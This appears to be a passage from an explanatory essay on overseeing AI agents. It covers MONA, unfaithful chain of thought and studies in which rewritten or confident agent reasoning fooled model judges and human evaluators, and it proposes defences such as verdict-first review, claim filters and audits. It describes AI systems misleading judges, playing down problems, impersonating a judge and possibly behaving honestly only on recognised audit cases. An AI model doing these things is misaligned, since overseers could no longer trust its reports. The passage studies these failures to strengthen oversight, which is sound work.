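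An agent trained with MONA provably earns at least as much reward as an expert, and sometimes more, under two conditions. The approval for each step must equal the total reward the expert would go on to earn from there, and the agent must perfectly maximise immediate reward plus this approval. If the approval reflects the best possible play instead of the expert's, the agent plays optimally. Real judges' scores are much less accurate than these results assume.

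Byrnes thinks the loss would be severe for advanced AI. He describes an employee who, whenever she writes an email, believes the world will end just before she sends it and that her boss will then judge the unsent message. She would care only about how it looks to him. Similarly, an AI designing an aeroplane might propose asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper steel. This may be what the project needs, but the judge would have to pick it out from perhaps a million similar proposals without knowing what the AI has learned so far. To judge such steps well, the judge might have to redo much of the project. Byrnes worries that his complaints have good answers, and he thinks today's systems may lose nothing.

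The judge can partly address this by reading the record up to that point and hearing an explanation. If the AI tells her that bolts from this supplier cracked in a simulated test, she can look up the test, and the question makes sense. But the more she relies on explanations to recognise good steps, the more an AI can gain by misleading her.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They would make an exception where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

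### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Suppose the clinic's agent asks for access to specialists' letters, saying that doctors could use them to prepare for long visits. The agent's real reason for asking may not matter much if the manager can see for herself that the preparation is worthwhile, but it does if she relies on the agent's explanation to predict what the agent will do with the letters.

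*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns against that kind of trust. A model might justify a medical recommendation with plausible steps without mentioning that it relied on a spurious correlation. Jia and Mu cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that had relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that rewarding outcomes makes stated reasoning more faithful at first, but the gains level off early.

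Explanations still contain some information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models were 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting another model's behaviour after reading its explanations. The most helpful explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

A judge who reads every step may also misjudge which ones matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a model's solutions to mathematics problems changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. They had the model finish each solution 50 times from every point in its reasoning. In one geometry solution, the model twice noted a possible mistake and went back to check. The two steps looked equally important, but one had no effect on the chance of reaching the same answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%.

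In the main test, only about 2% of steps had a substantial effect. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to find these steps, the best model scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Special training helped considerably with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones. The models did even worse at finding the steps that affected the chance of a correct answer, a task closer to the judge's role in MONA. A person may find a booking rule easier to judge than a line of algebra because she can picture the patients the rule affects.

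One way to test a stated reason is to change the circumstances it mentions and see whether the AI behaves differently. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such tests in *Would this change your answer?* for about one or two dollars per behaviour. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function named its two inputs "max" and "min", which suggested the wrong range. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

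The clinic's manager could test her agent the same way before any patient is affected. If the agent says it requires the letters because they shorten visits, she can ask a fresh copy to design a rule for a clinic where letters don't affect the length of visits. If the copy still requires them, shorter visits were probably not the main reason.

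## When arguments mislead, and when to shut them out

The clinic's manager only has time to test a few of the agent's stated reasons on fresh copies. She judges the rest by how convincing they sound. Several recent experiments measured how much this harms judgment by giving judges the same work with and without an AI's case for it, or with an honest account of it and a misleading one.

### Model judges that believe the commentary

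*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested nine models as judges of web agents, which do tasks such as shopping or booking a room online. For each of 800 runs, the judge saw the agent's actions, screenshots and chain of thought, and decided whether the agent had completed the task. The researchers then had another model rewrite the chain of thought in failed runs. They left the actions and screenshots unchanged, so any new verdict of success came from the rewritten text.

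In one run, the user wanted a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, starting on 30 March, and the agent clicked on 31 March. The judge noticed and failed the run. When the agent's reasoning was rewritten to say that it had selected 30 March, the same judge passed the run, although the record still showed the click on 31 March.

Rewrites that invented progress did the most harm. They raised the share of failed runs that two judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, accepted by 20 to 30 percentage points. GPT-4o's share went from 29% with the original reasoning to about 56%. Rewrites that only made the tone more confident typically added 5 to 10 points. The rate for o4-mini rose by only 7.5 points, but that more than doubled its original 6.4%. GPT-4o and o4-mini had almost the same F1 on unaltered runs, 0.85 and 0.87, so a judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to how easily it could be fooled.

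Warnings helped only partly. Telling judges in the prompt to rely on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly reduced the rise from 7.5 points to 3 for o4-mini, from 27 to 18 for GPT-4o and from 36 to 32 for a smaller model, Pixtral-12B. Taking a majority vote over many verdicts, or letting the judge think longer, also helped somewhat. But judges using these measures rejected more runs in which the agent had succeeded. The researchers concluded that the measures mainly made judges stricter, without making them better at telling real progress from invented.

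The researchers also tried removing the agents' unaltered reasoning. These judges still saw the record of actions and screenshots, so they were insulated rather than outcome-only. They recognised fewer true successes, with a drop of up to 13 points for o4-mini, and their precision barely improved. A list of clicks is probably hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was trying to do. Ghafouri's clinical judges had gained nothing overall from reading the agents' reasoning, but that experiment measured how well they told faulty runs from clean ones. Here the main loss was in recognising true successes.

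In these tests, the researchers' rewriting model produced the misleading text, rather than an agent trying to pass. A smaller experiment was closer to ordinary use. Two agents attempted the same 50 tasks, and one was told to write confidently and play down problems. They succeeded about equally often, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 20 and 23 percentage points.

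### People who read explanations

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, a platform that funds social enterprises. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 health proposals should go to the next round. They worked unaided, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

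The rationales made evaluators follow GPT-4 more often without improving their decisions. In the 2025 version of the study, evaluators screened better with GPT-4's recommendations than unaided, whether or not they saw rationales. In a 2026 revision, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, said on ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that when GPT-4 advised rejecting a good proposal, evaluators overrode it about 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation, but 40% of the time if they also read a rationale.

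An earlier report on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, found that rationales raised agreement with GPT-4's recommendations by 12 percentage points on subjective criteria but made no significant difference on objective, measurable ones. Experts were as susceptible as everyone else, though expertise does seem to help in some fields. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians caught more of an AI's wrong skin diagnoses than people without medical training, who tended to defer to it.

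GPT-4 was assessing other people's proposals, and its rationales were most influential when they argued for rejection. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the revision by the technology company Okoone, explained rejections led evaluators to pass fewer proposals, both weak and good. An AI that defends its own work instead pushes a judge towards acceptance. The experiment therefore shows that a rationale can stop people from checking, but it doesn't measure how much flawed work an AI could persuade them to approve.

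In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants used tables of facts about people to predict whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. They saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

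Accuracy was about the same in all four conditions. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and the extremely persuasive, exaggerated style had less effect. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so they did not help people judge when to follow the AI.

Other studies found small effects or none. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people correctly followed or overrode the AI more often with explanations, by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But they overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%), so the gain came from following correct advice more often.

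Another result became weaker in revision. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), Cohen, Kraus and colleagues first reported a "persuasion paradox", in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it explained itself and 37.5% when it gave only a number for its confidence. The August 2026 revision kept these figures but dropped the word "persuasion" and reported that differences among the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

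Even an honest argument can settle a question that the evidence leaves open. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent and made a policy recommendation. At each of four analytical choices, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, picked by coin flip. The specialists followed the agent 86% of the time. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated its talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Because both options were defensible, following the agent was not necessarily an error. But the specialists were supposed to exercise independent judgment, and their choices were largely determined by coin flips.

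Warnings can make people less compliant without making them better at noticing manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), people followed a steered recommendation 71.7% of the time without help and 53.7% of the time when warnings appeared during the conversation. None of the interventions improved their ability to flag manipulative messages.

### A recommendation is not a result

In Lane's study, evaluators did better when GPT-4's recommendations came without rationales. But a recommendation without a rationale is still testimony, and the evaluators could also read the proposals, so they were not judging the AI by results alone. The result of a health proposal would be what the project did for patients, perhaps years later. The recommendations helped even without rationales because GPT-4's advice was good enough to improve on what evaluators did unaided.

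Withholding an AI's reasons gives little protection when its advice is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could decline to answer difficult questions. The researchers chose questions that the AI answered wrongly. Access to its advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, even when the advice appeared on the screen unrequested. People with the advice were correct about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

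An agent's report of "task completed" is testimony too, so a judge who wants protection from persuasion has to remove it as well.

### A break-even rule

Arguments can reveal flaws that a judge would have missed, and they can talk her out of objections she would have made. A simple rule compares the two effects. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and it counts only flawed work:

- c is the share of flawed work that the judge rejects on results alone.
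- e is the share of the flaws she misses for which an argument gives her a pointer she can check.
- v is the chance that she checks it.
- m is the share of the flawed work she would have rejected that an argument talks her into accepting.

Without arguments, she misses a share 1 − c of the flawed work. Arguments let her catch (1 − c)ev of it, assuming that she rejects the work once she has confirmed the flaw. They also make her accept cm that she would have rejected. Hearing arguments therefore catches more flaws if

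(1 − c)ev > cm.

With e = 0.6 and m = 0.3, the effects on 100 flawed pieces of work are:

| Rejected on results alone (c) | Chance of checking (v) | Extra flaws caught | Flaws talked past the judge | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 24 | 15 | Listen |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 27 | Shut arguments out |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 9 | 15 | Shut arguments out |

A judge who already catches most flaws has little to gain from arguments and a lot to lose. Rearranging the rule gives the point at which she should stop listening:

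c = ev / (ev + m).

With v = 0.8, she should listen only if she catches fewer than about 62% of flaws on her own. With v = 0.3, the limit falls to 37.5%.

The tasks discussed earlier are the extreme cases. When an AI reports two factors of a number, the judge can catch every error by multiplying, so c = 1 and an argument can only mislead her. When an agent pays the correct refund but skips the eligibility check, a judge who accepts every correct refund catches none of these faults, so c = 0. An argument can't make her miss more of them and may reveal some.

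The value of e depends heavily on who is speaking. An AI defending its own work has little reason to point out flaws in it, so e is close to zero and, under the rule, it is nearly always better to shut out the defence. This fits Elasky and colleagues' mathematics results, in which all three judges did worse with a one-sided defence than with the answer alone. An opponent who gains from finding a flaw can make e much larger.

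Arguments may also lower v by giving the judge something to read instead of the work. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eye movements while they decided whether to accept an AI's changes to a shift plan. Explanations drew their attention away from the plan, though they didn't significantly change how many suggestions people accepted. Elasky and colleagues saw a similar effect in one model judge, which did less of its own checking after a critic had commented.

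Checking doesn't always help either. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. So v should count only checks that could change the judge's mind. For example, a search for articles on the benefits of well-prepared visits wouldn't count, because the clinic's manager will find some whether or not her patients can get appointments.

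Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier research that seemed to show that a simple method of oversight helped. They suggest that judges often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This works while the model is usually right, but it catches no errors on the questions where judges most need help.

*Gaming the Judge* provides a near-worst-case value for m. GPT-4o reversed 42% of its correct rejections when the reasoning included invented progress. If v = 0.8 and e = 0.6, an m of 0.42 lowers the limit on c from 62% to 53%. But these figures come from different settings, and nobody has measured all four quantities together on one task.

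### What the rule leaves out

The rule ignores good work that a judge wrongly rejects, which an AI's explanation may save. The figures for o4-mini show how much this can matter. Reading the agent's reasoning helped it recognise 13 points more of the successful runs, while misleading reasoning made it accept 7.5 points more of the failed ones. Let f be the share of runs that fail, and suppose that one wrongful acceptance does as much harm as K wrongful rejections. If every failed run comes with misleading reasoning, reading the reasoning is worthwhile when

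13(1 − f) > 7.5Kf.

K must be below about 1.7 if half of the runs fail, but it can be as high as 15 if only one in ten fails. So if an agent seldom fails, a judge might read its reasoning even though some of it is false, unless wrongly accepting a run would be very harmful, as it often is in training.

The rule also treats the AI as fixed, but training on the judge's verdicts changes it. If the AI can argue, training rewards arguments that win approval, which raises m. Kenton and colleagues' debater learned to impersonate the judge when no opponent could object. Earlier, in 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training a model on people's approval made its wrong answers more convincing without making it better at the tasks. If the judge shuts arguments out, training instead rewards flaws that don't show in the result, and c falls. A developer would therefore have to re-estimate the rule's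 quantities during training.

### A verdict before the argument

A judge can use the evidence in an AI's argument and still reduce the argument's influence by reading it last. She first examines the result, and the record if she has it, writes down her verdict and her reasons, and only then reads the argument.

Forensic scientists call a similar procedure *sequential unmasking*. A fingerprint examiner marks the features she can see in a smudged crime-scene print before she looks at the suspect's print. If she saw the suspect's print first, she might think she saw its features in the smudge.

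Some evidence suggests that people and an AI do worse together when the AI gives its answer and reasons before the person has tried the problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues that found this. The 2022 paper's own participants seem to have noticed the same thing in their notes.

A judge that has recorded a verdict may still change it when challenged. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose the better of two responses and then challenged their choices. The models almost always repeated their verdict when asked again neutrally. When the challenge favoured the other response, they reversed 49% of their verdicts, and Dutta and Moharir classed 64% of these reversals as harmful. Appeals to authority worked better than reasons. In a second test, the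 challenge favoured a response chosen without regard to the first verdict. The models changed 19% of their verdicts, but the net shift towards the favoured response was no greater than under neutral questioning. The challenges seem to have made the verdicts less stable more than they moved them towards a particular response.

An agent's lean can also change the minds of people who have already taken a side. In Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment, it raised the rate at which specialists switched sides by 53 percentage points.

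An evaluator therefore needs a rule about what can overturn her first verdict. The clinic's manager could decide to change a rejection to an approval only because of a fact she has checked herself, such as a list of long appointments that moved to a partner clinic. Under a stricter rule, the AI's arguments could never turn a rejection into an approval. That would make m zero, so arguments could only add to the flaws she catches. But she would also reject all the good work that an explanation could have saved, and an opponent could still use objections she doesn't check to talk her out of approving sound work.

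The main difficulty for a human evaluator is finding time to form a view before reading the argument. An engineer with four minutes to review a change can't do both. This is much easier with a model judge. A developer can run one copy with the argument and another without it, so the argument can't influence the second copy's verdict, and then send the cases where the copies disagree to a person.

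### Admitting only claims the judge can check

*Gaming the Judge* recommends judging mechanisms that check an agent's claims against observable evidence. One way is to filter the argument before it reaches the judge. The clinic's agent would submit a list of claims, each with a line of the log, a count or a named appointment to confirm it. Another person, or a program, would strike out anything without such evidence. The manager would still see "the clinic held 212 long appointments in March", because the appointments can be counted, but would not see "better-prepared visits free up capacity".

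The filter is meant to lower m without changing e. It may also raise v, because each remaining claim comes with a short check. People who look at evidence seem to trust AI less readily than people who read its explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the AI may have looked for the evidence.

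A filter can't stop an AI from choosing which true facts to present, so the clinic agent's memo could mislead even if every figure in it passed. Letting an opponent submit its own claims reduces this problem.

The filter would also remove some sound arguments. If an AI objects that a drug trial used the wrong statistical model, the objection may be decisive, but a judge without statistical training can't check it. With the objection removed, she would approve a flawed trial. She could send such claims to a specialist, but she would then have to take the specialist's answer on trust.

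A person or program must also decide what counts as checkable, and has to read the unfiltered argument to do so. A program that only tests whether a cited line exists is hard to persuade, but it accepts irrelevant citations. A model can also judge relevance, but the AI can try to persuade it.

### Reasons for and against, with no recommendation

An AI can also present the case for each option without recommending one. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, compared this format with a recommendation accompanied by an explanation. Their 450 participants reported illegal social-media posts and chose the provision of German law that each post broke. The first group had no AI. For the second, the AI highlighted one provision and explained why it applied. For the third, it gave arguments for and against several provisions without highlighting any.

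Each participant with AI help saw one post on which the AI was right and one on which it was wrong:

| | One explained recommendation | Arguments for and against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

In the third group's format too, the AI gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision than for the alternatives, so it was still pushing people towards its error. People resisted much better when they could see arguments for the alternatives. The improvement was smallest when the AI suggested a plainly irrelevant provision, a mistake that people often caught anyway.

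The small loss when the AI was right could be chance. If it is real, the better format depends on how often the AI errs. With an error rate of x, arguments for and against give higher accuracy overall if

28x > 4.7(1 − x),

which holds when x is more than about 14%. For an AI that errs less often, the explained recommendation would do slightly better on average, although its users would still miss more of the AI's errors. Sekwenz and colleagues also found no improvement in the reasons that participants wrote for their reports.

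Withholding a recommendation doesn't always help. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians who saw a recommended treatment chose the best one in 56.3% of cases, compared with 42.9% for those who saw only a list of options to avoid. The recommendation was the best treatment only about 32% of the time, so the physicians evidently overrode much of the bad advice. None of the formats differed significantly from no AI help. The physicians could draw on their own knowledge, whereas most of Sekwenz's participants probably knew little German criminal law. An evaluator who knows the subject may benefit from having a recommendation to argue against.

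### Audits on cases with known results

People can learn to distrust a misleading AI if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI. With some participants the AI always argued for the right answer, and with others it always argued for the wrong one.

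When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Conversation also persuaded people much more than a hint alone.

Arguing for the truth gave the AI an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. This is less encouraging than Trouche and colleagues' results with puzzles that had short proofs. Unlike a printed argument, Jones and colleagues' AI could also adapt to each person's objections.

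A judge can get such feedback through audits, in which someone mixes in unmarked cases whose results are already known and afterwards tells the judge how she did. For example, the clinic's manager might ask the agent to argue for a booking rule that another clinic tried two years ago, with results that a colleague knows and she doesn't. If the memo persuades her to approve the rule and her colleague then tells her that it shut patients out, she learns something about how to read the next memo.

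Audits can also supply the numbers for the break-even rule. An auditor gives judges flawed work, with arguments for some and without for others, and compares the verdicts. To estimate an m of about 0.3 to within ten percentage points, she needs roughly

1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² ≈ 81

flawed pieces of work that the judge rejects on results alone. If the judge rejects half of all flawed work, that means about 160 flawed cases, and more for each kind of task or argument that the auditor wants to distinguish.

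Feedback helps less when the AI is usually right. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been correct, but explanations still increased reliance on the AI's wrong predictions. People learn to follow an AI that is right seven times in ten, and twenty decisions are too few to learn which predictions to doubt.

Audit cases must also resemble the ones that matter. Known results are easiest to collect for short tasks with clear answers, but arguments have the most influence when results are late or ambiguous. An AI that could recognise audit cases might argue honestly about them and mislead the judge about the rest. The clinic can reduce this risk by removing dates and names from old booking rules, but an agent with access to the patient database could still work out that a rule came from another clinic.
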